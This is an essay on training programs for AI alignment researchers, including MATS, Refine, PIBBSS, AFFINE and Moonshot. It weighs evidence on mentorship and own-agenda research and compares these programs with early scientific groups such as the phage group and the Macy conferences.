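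Mathematicians keep good records of who supervised whom. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used them to study 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, measuring success by the number of students each went on to train. This is an odd measure, but mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained far more than others.

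To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the records 1,000 times, swapping supervisors among students who had graduated in the same year, and compared the real records with the shuffled ones.

| Supervisor's total number of students | When the student graduated | Students trained later, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Any time | 37% more |
| 10 or more | First third of the supervisor's career | 29% more |
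| 10 or more | Last third of the supervisor's career | 31% fewer |

If chance alone would give a mathematician five students, one taught early in a prolific supervisor's career would train about 6.5, and one taught late in it about 3.5. In an article from Northwestern University's McCormick School of Engineering, Malmgren says this is because successful people have to oversee a growing number of others, so they spend less time with each. MATS alumni similarly noticed that the mentors who helped them least generally had very little time for them or little mentoring experience.

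The study can't show that lack of time is the cause. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that ambitious students may seek out a promising supervisor early, while students with other plans come later. Students also can't act on the result directly, because nobody knows at the start of a career which supervisors will end up with ten students. But a newcomer can ask how many other people the mentor is supervising and how often they meet.

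*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looked at tens of thousands of scientists from 1960 onward. Uzzi told Chemistry World that working with a mentor who later won a prize doubled or quadrupled a student's chance of an outstanding career. Because the prize came later, it can't have attracted the student or helped the student's early career. The student might still have been unusually good at spotting a talented mentor, or the mentor at spotting a talented student.

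The same study found that students had the greatest impact when they became intellectually independent and broke from their mentors' topics. This seems to contradict the pivot penalty, but a former student can leave a mentor's topic and still use the mentor's methods, which makes the pivot smaller. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a scientist with a good idea of her own has a reason to leave, while one without may sensibly stay.

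*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, a study of biomedical researchers, found that trainees were more likely to get an independent position if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors worked on different topics and the trainees connected the two. But among those who got a position, the ones who stayed closer to their doctoral mentor's research trained more people. Someone who wants a large laboratory might therefore do well to stay closer to their doctoral mentor's research than someone who wants an original result.

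A second mentor may also help. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020), a study of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighboring fields, found that doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. Those whose supervisors came from very different specialties were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. That risk is reasonable for exploratory research, where a few good results can make up for many failures, but harder to accept for a newcomer who needs a job next year.

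All these mentors had years to teach their students. A fellow who leaves her mentor's topic in week five of twelve hasn't had time to learn much that she could apply to another. The studies give some support to a program in which people start on the mentor's question and move to their own during the extension, as long as the extension doesn't simply reward them for continuing.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

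In December 2024 John Wentworth, who had mentored Garrett and colleagues at MATS, argued in his post *The Field of AI Alignment* that the whole field was drifting toward easy problems. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth asks readers to imagine two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who both enter a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realizes she has no way to make progress, and moves to governance. Bob continues because he has some small results, which encourage him and show his funders that he is making progress. The field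 loses the person working on the harder problem, even though nobody has compared the value of the two.

The stopping model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers all choose promising directions, half with fast feedback (*q* = 0.5) and half with slow feedback (*q* = 0.05). Only those who see an encouraging sign before their time runs out stay in research.

| Time allowed | Fast directions that survive | Slow directions that survive | Slow share of the survivors |
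|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| 9 months | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 27% |
| 15 months | 50 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 35% |

A three-month program would reduce the share of slow directions from half to about a seventh, even though everyone started with a promising direction. The longer periods correspond to MATS with a 6- or 12-month extension. Extensions therefore weaken this effect considerably, but only if fellows can get one without showing results from the first three months.

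Wentworth thinks researchers also avoid hard problems before any funder has judged their work. His third character, Carol, realizes that a model might tamper with the sensors people use to check it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, can't think where to start, and returns to an easier version of the problem. She can always justify this afterward, for instance by saying future AI systems will solve the rest.

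He blames recruitment for much of this. He believes that most newcomers come from student clubs and that few know enough mathematics and science to find a way to approach the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly a physics postdoc's knowledge and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field. He had tried to train others himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

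The claim about recruitment looks wrong, at least for MATS. Someone with access to the program's figures replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programs were undergraduates. About half of those admitted were working professionals, and student groups ranked below personal recommendations, posts on X and online courses as a source of applicants.

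A more serious objection is that theorists don't agree on which problems are the hard ones. Someone who refuses to be distracted may spend ten years on an irrelevant question or a hopeless approach. One commenter guessed that such persistence had historically done as much damage as the attraction of easy problems. Others argued that agent foundations lacked reliable feedback, so researchers could produce elegant mathematics without learning whether it helped. This is especially dangerous for beginners, who have no earlier successes to help them judge whether being stuck is normal.

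Easy problems can also turn out to matter. A commenter recalled that many researchers once dismissed simply making language models larger, and that some of the papers that now look most important attracted little attention at first. He thought interpretability might be in the same position. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and said it might plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. About a year later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift toward work with quicker benefits, and Anthropic's did the same a year after that. These shifts fit Wentworth's account of the incentives, but the teams may also have been responding sensibly to models that had become dangerous sooner.

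The argument over mentorship programs began when a physics student asked whether to apply to MATS. One side said yes, even if her project proved useless, because she would hear the arguments for many research directions and could drop the project afterward. The other side replied that the program would use up her energy and hope, and put her among people who expected her to keep producing applications and papers. One researcher who had stopped chasing papers said they would have done so sooner without short grants that required visible progress.

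That testimony comes from one person, but it describes the mechanism Wentworth proposed, and a defender of MATS accepted part of it. The defender wrote that fellows ideally shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and that some should have one or two years of unconditional funding. Kidd has since announced plans for a residency of that length at MATS, but it is for senior researchers, who have less need for protection from funding pressure.

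Some alumni do start new agendas. Timaeus is the best counterexample to Wentworth's story, since it pursued a difficult mathematical theory, and its founder Jesse Hoogland recommends MATS to anyone considering AI safety. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd distinguishes "Connectors", who define new agendas, from "Iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments. Employers have historically wanted Iterators most, and a project designed by a mentor is good training for that job. Demand is beginning to change as AI agents take over more of the engineering. If this continues, a program that mostly teaches people to carry out someone else's experiments will train them for the work that agents do best.

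### What a controlled test would compare

A randomized test could separate the effects of mentorship from those of selection. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and had about 63 people on its waiting list. It could hold a lottery among applicants near the cutoff, whom mentors find hard to rank. Since applications predict performance poorly, MATS would probably lose little by choosing among them at random.

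The lottery should sort people into three groups. The first would join MATS and work on a mentor's project. The second would have the same mentors and meetings but choose their own questions. Each person in the third would receive $40,800, the cost of an additional fellow, to spend on research as they liked. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the assigned question helps or holds people back, and comparing the second and third would show how much the mentor and the rest of the program add.

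Four or five years later, researchers who didn't know which group each person had been in would look for work that outsiders had used. They should also record how many people had left research and whether those who stayed had moved toward problems with faster feedback, as Wentworth would predict.

The main obstacle to the test is the number of people required. With 60 in each group, the test would have a reasonable chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who work in the field. If the program instead doubled the share who produce a durable result from 5% to 10%, the test would need about 430 people in each group to detect it reliably. Even with three cohorts a year and 60 people per group in each cohort, recruiting them would take more than two years, not counting the wait for results.

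An outside organization should run the test. Kidd has endorsed the idea of an independent evaluator for AI safety, modeled on the charity evaluator GiveWell, and says he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest.

Staff at MATS find it plausible that one to five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact. Mentors would probably admit most of those fellows without a lottery. A lottery could therefore show whether MATS should add places at the margin, but even a large one could not show how much the program had helped its best fellows.

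## Programs that ask participants to find their own agenda

Own-agenda programs let newcomers choose their own research question instead of joining a mentor's project, where the question is already chosen. They do this in the hope that some participants will find an approach that no current mentor would have suggested.

The case for such programs depends on how promising the existing agendas are. If one of them will probably work, the field mostly needs more people working on it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that the field needs far more approaches, and that the available mentorship steers people toward the few it already has. Adam Shimi, who wrote it, thinks the history of science shows that important discoveries often come from many people attacking a problem in different ways, and that some of their failures are productive mistakes that others can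 build on.

### Refine

Shimi tested this idea with Refine, which Conjecture hosted from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The five participants received a stipend, housing and travel. Two already knew alignment research well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

No mentors handed out projects. Shimi, a generalist, advised all the participants himself so that they could get feedback without taking on a specialist's assumptions. Conjecture planned two weeks of study, mostly in the history and philosophy of science, followed by ten weeks of coming up with ideas, getting feedback and writing. The first blog post day came after only one week of readings and exercises. By the end, participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

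Conjecture's Refine program aimed to produce new researchers comparable to Wentworth or Hubinger, with radically different agendas of their own. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judges that none of its five participants met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

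Shimi blames his recruiting first. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were similar to each other, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thinks he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start at once, could handle the strain of independent work, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Each of the five needed to improve in at least one of these ways.

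His third reason is that he came to think the training should have started with a quick survey of the field and practice at finding holes in people's models of the problem. Much of the program went instead to discussing two of his own ideas and commenting on participants' proposals. Without the survey and practice, he had to spend a lot of effort translating participants' ideas into something relevant to alignment.

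This last change is the easiest to make, as long as participants write down their own questions before they all pick up the same assumptions from the survey.

Two people who discussed Refine more than a year later thought Shimi's verdict was too harsh. One expected very few radically new directions even from a program that did everything right, and thought success would usually mean variations on existing approaches. The other would have asked experienced researchers whether the participants were on their way to something new. Both thought three months was too short.

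If a small group finds no radically new agenda, that is only weak evidence against the program. If each participant had a 10% chance of finding one, a group of five would find none 59% of the time. A result of 0 out of 5 is strong evidence only against individual success rates above about 45%, which would have been unrealistic to expect.

Conjecture published the verdict on Refine on November 24, 2022, a day after it gave up on "Simulators", and this judgment may also have been premature. In 2023, one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helped found Timaeus, and another, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, a small group working on agent foundations. Linda Linsefors continued to organize programs for newcomers, as she had before Refine. Timaeus has the kind of agenda Shimi hoped for, but it rests on mathematics from Murfet and others, and MATS probably helped it start sooner, so Refine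 may have contributed very little.

The 25 posts are inconclusive. Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine* lists four of the participants' posts with 13 to 18 points on the Alignment Forum, while Shimi's account of what went wrong has 51.

Shimi didn't run a second cohort. He had come to distrust the goal of training people to find new agendas, because it leaves them to answer the hard question of what to do about alignment. He had his own plan for answering that question, and he thought he was worse at running programs than most people who run them. MATS and PIBBSS had also begun to fill the gap, though he doubted that MATS would reach people from very different backgrounds.

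### PIBBSS and the other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) deliberately recruits researchers from other fields for a three-month summer fellowship and pairs them with alignment mentors. The fellowship is partly a mentorship program, but each fellow has expertise that the mentor lacks, so the two have to work out a question together.

The fellowship had 121 applicants in 2022. About 60 did a work task, about 40 had an interview, and 20 got a place. The fellows included philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists, biologists and economists, and only four had taken part in technical discussions of AI risk before. They spent six weeks in a reading group before the 12-week fellowship, which included weekly check-ins, regular talks and two retreats.

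PIBBSS aimed to bring ideas from these fields into alignment and to persuade some of the fellows to stay. The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, and that the program had significantly changed the direction of 12. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the program had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

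The main disappointment was how little anyone had written down. When a reader asked why the organizers had praised three projects without linking to them, the organizers replied that much of the work was still unpublished, because fellows were continuing it, had sent it to journals or had meant it mainly for their mentors. The organizers also suspected that fellows had favored slow papers over quick forum posts because of their academic careers.

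PIBBSS had no trouble attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists. It did less well with biologists and computational social scientists, and badly with people from legal theory, political theory, institutional economics and sociology.

Fellows' progress depended heavily on which part of alignment they chose. Nine of the 18 projects were about the theory of agents, complex systems or digital minds. These made progress most consistently, because a decision theorist or a neuroscientist could keep much the same questions and vocabulary as before. Still, only about half of the nine gained momentum.

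Five projects tried to explain how today's machine learning systems work, and these were harder. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to the training of a neural network first has to decide what corresponds to an organism, a generation or a mutation, and nobody has a good mapping between the two fields. The projects that succeeded mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. Mentors were less excited about these five projects than about the other groups of projects.

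This is roughly what one would expect from the pivot penalty, since the fellows who had the easiest time stayed close to their earlier work. But PIBBSS acknowledges that such research helps with alignment only indirectly, by improving people's foresight or supplying ideas for later work on real systems. A group that chooses outside experts by how quickly they get started may therefore end up with the least practical questions.

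The organizers changed the format in 2023. According to PIBBSS (2024), at the start, middle and end of the program the 18 fellows submitted reports on their goal, their plan, how the work would help and how it might fail. They spent the second half of the program together in Prague and presented their projects at a symposium with about 170 visitors. Only one of the 18 is listed as having submitted no written work.

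The reports were a gentle writing quota, and the organizers believe they helped. But fellows that year also had about three more years of research experience on average, which could explain much of the improvement.

A handful of PIBBSS's 2023 fellows worked without a mentor. The organizers allowed this only when they were excited about the fellow's question and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone, and they thought it went well. This is encouraging for own-agenda programs, but it is weak evidence about how newcomers who haven't found a question yet would do.

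Most of the 2023 projects again drew on the natural sciences. Matthew Lutz, for example, used his research on army ants to look for abilities that might emerge in groups of language models. But the only project marked as published came from a law professor, Gabriel Weil. He proposed holding AI developers liable for harm even if they weren't careless, with punitive damages to cover disasters too large to insure. Weil could apply a standard question in his field, who should pay for a harm, to a new kind of harm. PIBBSS may have had trouble with social scientists mainly because it couldn't recruit enough of them.

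Failed attempts to transfer ideas between fields can also be useful. One fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience can't be applied directly to interpretability, and that some may be of no use there. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would satisfy a list of attractive properties in decision theory. The algorithm he found lacked some important properties, but he also worked out which properties conflict, so others needn't look for an algorithm that has them all.

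### AFFINE and the case against quick results

PIBBSS responded to a lack of written work by asking for more. AFFINE, which ran its first month-long seminar in spring 2026, required no research output.

AFFINE argues that funders and colleagues reward work whose value they can easily see, and that most programs give people only a few months to produce it. In a field that hasn't settled on its basic concepts, the only reliable way to produce such work in time is to use an existing description of the problem. Newcomers who might have found a better description therefore end up working on easier, related problems.

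Wentworth had made a similar complaint about the whole field. AFFINE adds that AI is improving fastest at well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check, so people will increasingly be needed to find the right questions. AI models' poor performance on Epoch AI's open-ended research tasks supports this for now.

The argument is strongest against programs that expect a paper and weaker against those that ask for other kinds of writing, because someone can explain a confusion clearly in a month without resolving it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, suggested something like this in the comments on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He worried that end-of-month presentations would bring back the pressure to publish, so he proposed giving full credit to speakers who present a basic question, describe sticking with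 it, and explain why the obvious answers are unsatisfying.

The seminar took place from April 28 to May 28 at a chateau in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, with 30 participants. The organizers had requested $179,520, or about $6,000 per participant. They looked for people who were technically skilled, would want to act if they thought human extinction was likely, and worked well with others. Richard Ngo, who later became one of the mentors, objected that a preference for team players might exclude some of the best scientists, and that people driven to save the world may be worse at open-ended theory. The organizers answered that they wanted to exclude incurious or reckless people and would gladly take odd or argumentative ones.

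AFFINE participants read about a topic, discussed it with others and then taught it to someone, much like the transmitters in MIRI's guide. No one mentor guided them through the month, and an app showed who was willing to explain each topic. AFFINE scheduled talks and workshops on four days of the week, and participants ran their own sessions on two others.

Participants tried to produce output even though none was required. According to one participant's comment, the organizers called a mandatory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop, because they were concentrating far too much on work they could show. The organizers concluded that participants hadn't believed they wouldn't be judged on output. In the end, they told everyone that the goal was to look in the right kind of direction, and that they didn't expect significant progress in a month. This suggests that the pressure AFFINE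 describes is real, and that removing a deadline isn't enough to remove it.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. These figures suggest that participants enjoyed the seminar and made friends who might read their drafts.

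Participants' ratings can't show whether the research will be any good. All five participants in Refine said they would highly recommend it and that it was more useful than what they would have done otherwise, yet the program scored zero on its own target. Ratings of one's own understanding are especially hard to interpret, because someone who is confident in a wrong picture of the problem would also rate their understanding highly. AFFINE's organizers themselves say that the numbers don't matter and point to the many whiteboards participants filled, but those are no better as evidence of research quality.

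Before the seminar, Johannes Mayer, who also became a mentor, had raised the more basic objection that the proposal didn't explain which skills make someone good at alignment research or how to teach them. In his experience, people escape from a hard problem by studying something like linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that participants first needed to know which lines of thought fail and why. About ten of them would work on research skills afterward in an 11-month fellowship, though he didn't expect most people to acquire those skills even then.

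The fellowship is essential to the plan. Benson-Tilsen had warned that much of what people learned in a month might be wasted without longer support. After the seminar, AFFINE was still looking for money to set up a longer fellowship and had scheduled a second seminar for January.

### The Moonshot Alignment Program

In 2025, the group AI Plans offered the part-time Moonshot Alignment Program, described in *directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*. The program invited people to look for ways of making AI do what we want that would still work for superintelligent systems. Teams of three to five would work online from August 2 to September 6, with each person contributing at least ten hours a week. They could choose from four tracks, including the theory of agents and designs inspired by the brain, or bring an original idea to a fifth.

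Applicants were supposed to send a CV, take a timed 15-question test, form teams and submit a proposal. The organizers would judge teams partly by how well they improved their proposals after feedback. At a final poster session, senior researchers would vote for the best projects.

The program attracted 298 applicants, about half of whom had PhDs, but only about 15 took part. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organizer blames a disorganized start that came two weeks late. AI Plans had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, but the organizer turned out to be the only person able to give it, which would take about 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Custom software for reviewing applications took several more days, and the guides to each research track required far more reading and mathematics than the team had expected.

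These mistakes are easy to fix. The organizer now plans to promise feedback to fewer people, start preparing at least three months ahead, and at first use a reading list instead of the guides. A commenter pointed out that the feedback could have waited until after the program.

The drop from 298 to 15 is almost no evidence of whether people can find their own agendas. The organizers never meant to accept everyone, and people who apply to a free online program often don't turn up, so the drop isn't a dropout rate. The organizer's account includes no research results from those who turned up.

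The design gave participants too little time, which better organization wouldn't have solved. Five weeks at ten hours a week is 50 hours, about a tenth of the time Refine's participants had. That may be enough to test one idea from an existing track, but a person who first has to find out what the problem is would probably spend most of it reading.

### What the organizers could have measured

All four programs could have collected better evidence at little extra cost.

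| Program | Evidence the organizers reported | What they could also have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | The director's count, about 25 posts, a leaving survey | Outside researchers' verdicts on each participant, repeated after three years |
| PIBBSS 2022 | Judgments by organizers and mentors | Later work by people who had an interview but no place |
| PIBBSS 2023 | A list of projects, comments from fellows and mentors | Later use of projects done with and without a mentor |
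| AFFINE | Participants' ratings, contacts after a month | Understanding before and after, graded blind |
| Moonshot | Number of applicants and participants | Why accepted applicants didn't take part, and what the 15 produced |

Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, had agreed to look at the work of at least some Refine participants and say whether it excited them. The retrospective mentions praise and criticism from alignment researchers but doesn't report a verdict on each participant. Shimi treats the praise as strong evidence because people in the field are usually negative, but readers can't check that judgment without knowing what the critics said.

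PIBBSS had the best opportunity to estimate its counterfactual effect, because about 20 people reached the interview stage in 2022 without getting a place. A short survey could have shown how many of them moved into alignment research anyway.

AFFINE is right that it can't measure how freely people think, but it could have roughly tested how well they understand alignment. Its proposal defined a disappointing result as a failure to produce promising people with a deep understanding of alignment. Each participant could have received a flawed alignment proposal on the first day and a different one on the last, with an hour each time to find out what was wrong with it. Half the group would have received the two proposals in the opposite order, and mentors would have graded the answers without knowing on which day they were written.

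To learn whether a program leads people to new agendas, organizers could ask each participant on the first day what they would work on and why, then ask again on the last day and two years later. Outside researchers could compare the answers with existing agendas. They would notice if everyone had moved toward the organizers' favorite topics, which a satisfaction survey would not reveal.

A single cohort is probably too small to show whether these programs lead participants to new agendas. If one participant in 20 finds a radically new agenda, a program needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The cohorts described here had about 88 participants in total, so the organizers would learn much more by asking all of them the same questions. They would first have to agree whether joining an agenda like Timaeus's counts as finding one.

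## Small groups at the start of other sciences

Most alignment programs are only a few years old, so it is too early to tell which of their ideas will last. Historians and sociologists have had much longer to study small groups that formed before their fields had an agreed problem. Three of these groups, in biology, cybernetics and ecology, worked in very different ways.

### The phage group

At the end of 1940 the physicist Max Delbrück met the microbiologist Salvador Luria, who was already working on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Luria later guessed that the two of them had been the only people interested in phages for the sake of molecular biology (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993). They wanted to know how one phage could enter a bacterium and some 200 come out half an hour later. A phage does little except copy itself, so the answer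 would probably reveal something about genes.

They could count phages with simple equipment. They diluted a sample, mixed a little of it with bacteria, spread the mixture on a dish and waited overnight. Each phage left a clear spot where it and its descendants had killed the bacteria. If a tenth of a milliliter of a sample diluted a millionfold left 150 spots, the original had 1.5 billion phages per milliliter.

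In 1943 Luria and Delbrück used equally simple methods on an old dispute. When phages attack a culture, a few bacteria survive and pass on their resistance. The dispute was over whether contact with the phage made these bacteria resistant or they had already mutated by chance. Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures, exposed each to phages and counted the survivors. If contact caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the variance of the counts would be about equal to their average. If the mutations came first, a few cultures would have far more survivors than the rest, because a mutation five divisions before the end leaves 32 resistant bacteria and a mutation one division before the end leaves two. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107. The variance was more than 60 times the average, so the mutations had come first.

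Most other phage researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. This made it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge, according to the biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, from the National Academies Press. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated the so-called "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

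Laboratories that study the same virus in the same bacterium can check each other's results. Suppose one finds 200 new phages per bacterium and another finds 60. One of them has made a mistake or discovered something, and they can find out which by repeating each other's experiment that week. If they were studying different viruses, they could both be right, and neither would learn much from the other. Eight laboratories with the same materials form 28 pairs that can check each other.

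The treaty also narrowed what the group studied. T1 to T7 kill the bacteria they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for generations, which biologists call lysogeny. Delbrück long doubted that it was real. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris met the group in 1946 and liked it but didn't join. Around 1949 he began working on lysogeny and, using a different bacterium, showed that it was real. Lysogeny later helped biologists understand how cells switch genes on and off. According to the National Academies Press memoir, many of the American researchers went on to work at Lwoff's institute for a time, so they had a good opportunity to learn about lysogeny.

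In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, and it ran every year for 26 years. Students, who ranged from new PhDs to well-known physicists, learned to do the experiments themselves. Applicants for the first course had to pass a test on large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions.

The students needed exponentials for the experiments. With an average of *m* phages per bacterium, a fraction *e*⁻ᵐ of the bacteria escape infection by chance. That is 37% with one phage per bacterium and 0.7% with five. A student who thought one phage per bacterium was enough to infect them all could waste a summer trying to explain a result that came from uninfected bacteria.

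About 130 people took the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them (23%) became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That share isn't directly comparable to the roughly 80% of earlier MATS alumni who work in AI safety or security, because becoming a recognized researcher in a tiny field is much harder than getting a job in one that is hiring. Neither figure shows what the students would have done without the programs. The memoir claims only that the course must have confirmed an interest its students already had.

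Blue Skies and Bench Space, a history of cancer research, goes further and traces virtually every lineage of American molecular biologists back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1969. But Wyatt (1972) notes in *When does Information become Knowledge?* that people generally date molecular biology from a 1944 paper by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, who were not in the phage group. They had found that DNA could permanently change a trait of pneumonia bacteria. In 1952, Hershey and Martha Chase published well-known evidence from phages that genes are made of DNA. The phage group may have done more to train the people who built the new field than to make its first great discovery.

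### Mullins's stages

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins reconstructed who had written to whom, worked together, published together and taught whom. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used these ties to divide the growth of the phage group into four stages:

1. In a paradigm group, a few people share a view of what is worth studying, but they have little regular contact.
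2. In a communication network, they write to each other, visit, and begin to recruit others.
3. In a cluster, several of them work in the same place and train students there.
4. In a specialty, those students have careers of their own elsewhere, and newcomers can join without knowing the founders.

The memoir's figures show how slowly the first part of this went.

| Year | People |
|---|---|
| 1940 | Two, by Luria's recollection |
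| 1947 | Eight at the first phage meeting, in Nashville |
| 1954 | About 130 had taken the course |
| 1970 | Well over 400 had taken the course |
| 1981 | Hundreds had attended the annual meetings |

Attendance would have been a poor way for a funder to judge the phage group in 1947. Only eight people came to its meeting that year, after nearly seven years of work, but Luria and Delbrück had already done their experiment with the 20 cultures, the group had agreed on its treaty in 1944, and its course was running.

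*The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes other specialties growing in much the same way. Researchers in several places start on similar problems without knowing about each other and publish in scattered journals. Once they notice their common interest, they begin to talk and argue, and gradually agree on problems, definitions and methods. Eventually they see their subject so differently that outsiders may have trouble following them.

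The stages describe groups that kept growing, and a group can stop at any of them. In Mullins's model, as Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarizes it, a group's success depends on whether it has a research program, meaning a supply of connected problems for its members to work on. The glossary adds that most groups do not succeed. The treaty and the course gave newcomers such a supply, since anyone who had spent a summer at Cold Spring Harbor could go home, order the same viruses and continue.

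### The Macy conferences

In spring 1948 Delbrück attended a very different kind of meeting, a Macy conference, as a prospective member, and he never returned. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* reports that in the 1960s he called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". His verdict may be unfair, because he gave it more than a decade later and the organizers had devoted the whole first day to language.

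The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation held ten of these conferences between 1946 and 1953. Their subject was feedback, in which the effects of a system's actions change what it does next. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools, then turns it off once the heating has warmed the room. Some participants believed the same principle would explain nerve cells, minds and societies.

The conferences usually lasted two days. A core group of 21 people attended the first one, including mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. The foundation's Frank Fremont-Smith planned to add up to five guests each time. Several people gave talks, and the others argued with them. The first program covered topics ranging from digital computers and nerve cells to neurosis and the philosophy of science. Fremont-Smith told everyone that each such group was an experiment,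 and that the foundation would arrange more meetings if this one excited them enough.

Participants also organized smaller meetings for outsiders. In September 1946 Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist in the core group, brought social scientists together to hear the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann explain the new ideas. Another member arranged a public conference in New York right after the second main one. These meetings reached influential sociologists who never attended the main series.

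The conferences were poor at settling arguments. At the second one, in October 1946, participants tried to clarify what psychologists meant by a "field" and by a "Gestalt", an organized whole that is more than its parts. They found they agreed on little and decided to wait until they could ask Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology. Köhler spoke a year later. Warren McCulloch, who chaired the conferences, and the mathematician Walter Pitts objected that his theory had no empirical basis. One of Köhler's allies threatened to resign over how the others had treated Köhler, and later did.

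A different dispute ended very quickly because, unlike the argument about Köhler's fields, it included a step that people could check. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message arguing that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, so there must be other mechanisms, perhaps inside each neuron. The physiologists were pleased, and McCulloch defended the simpler model of neurons that he and Pitts had published. Then Pitts showed that von Neumann's calculation was wrong. Von Neumann's conclusion could still have been right, but everyone in the room could see that this argument for it had failed.

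The organizers also kept few records, and nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences. The anthropologist Margaret Mead took notes in a private shorthand that others can't read, and McCulloch had to write a summary of the first three meetings afterward. Someone who joined at the fifth conference couldn't look up what the group had already tried and abandoned.

The group also kept renaming its subject. The conference series had gone through three long titles by the time Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Austria, became editor of the proceedings, partly to practice his English. He found the current title daunting and suggested "cybernetics", the title of Wiener's recent book. The group happily agreed, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

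### What spread from the conferences, and what didn't

Many fields took up the conferences' ideas. Bateson's use of feedback to describe families influenced family therapy, and historians trace parts of cognitive science and AI to the same discussions. How much of this the conferences caused is less clear. *The Macy Conferences* (Whitaker, 2003) argues that the main ideas were already present at a single meeting in 1942, and that the ten conferences added little except the name and some discussion of information theory. Engineers had already been analyzing feedback for decades. The social scientists at the 1942 meeting were excited and well connected, so they might have spread the ideas without the conferences, though more slowly.

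Cybernetics became a field of sorts, with societies, journals and, especially in the Soviet Union, large institutes, but it never became a discipline on the scale of molecular biology. Whitaker points out that the mathematicians and psychologists who took part did not change fields. In his closing summary, McCulloch said that they had got to know each other better and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

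Whitaker thinks the participants in the Macy conferences mostly wanted to see whether feedback was useful in their own research. According to the description of Pias's *Cybernetics*, an edition of the conference transcripts, they wanted a universal theory of regulation and control for living things, machines and economies. Each may be true of different participants, but a group that never decides between these aims will have trouble telling whether it is succeeding.

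The choice of members also held the conferences back. Wiener and von Neumann said at the first one that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, yet no economist or political scientist ever attended. Most participants came from neuroscience and psychology, and members often invited people who shared their views, so the same camps faced each other year after year. The conferences had no course or laboratory. A student excited by cybernetics in 1950 had nothing like the phages T1 to T7 to take home, and usually had to build a career in another department.

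This was a reasonable design for spreading a few useful concepts, and it took only two days a year, but it was a bad way to find out which of the concepts were true.

### The Resilience Alliance

Ecology was among the fields that took up feedback. When fertilizer runs into a clear lake, the lake may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn murky. It may then stay murky even after farmers cut back, because the plants that kept the water clear can't grow without light. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used the word resilience for how much disturbance a system can absorb before it changes in this way. A network of ecologists and social scientists later formed around him and became the Resilience Alliance.

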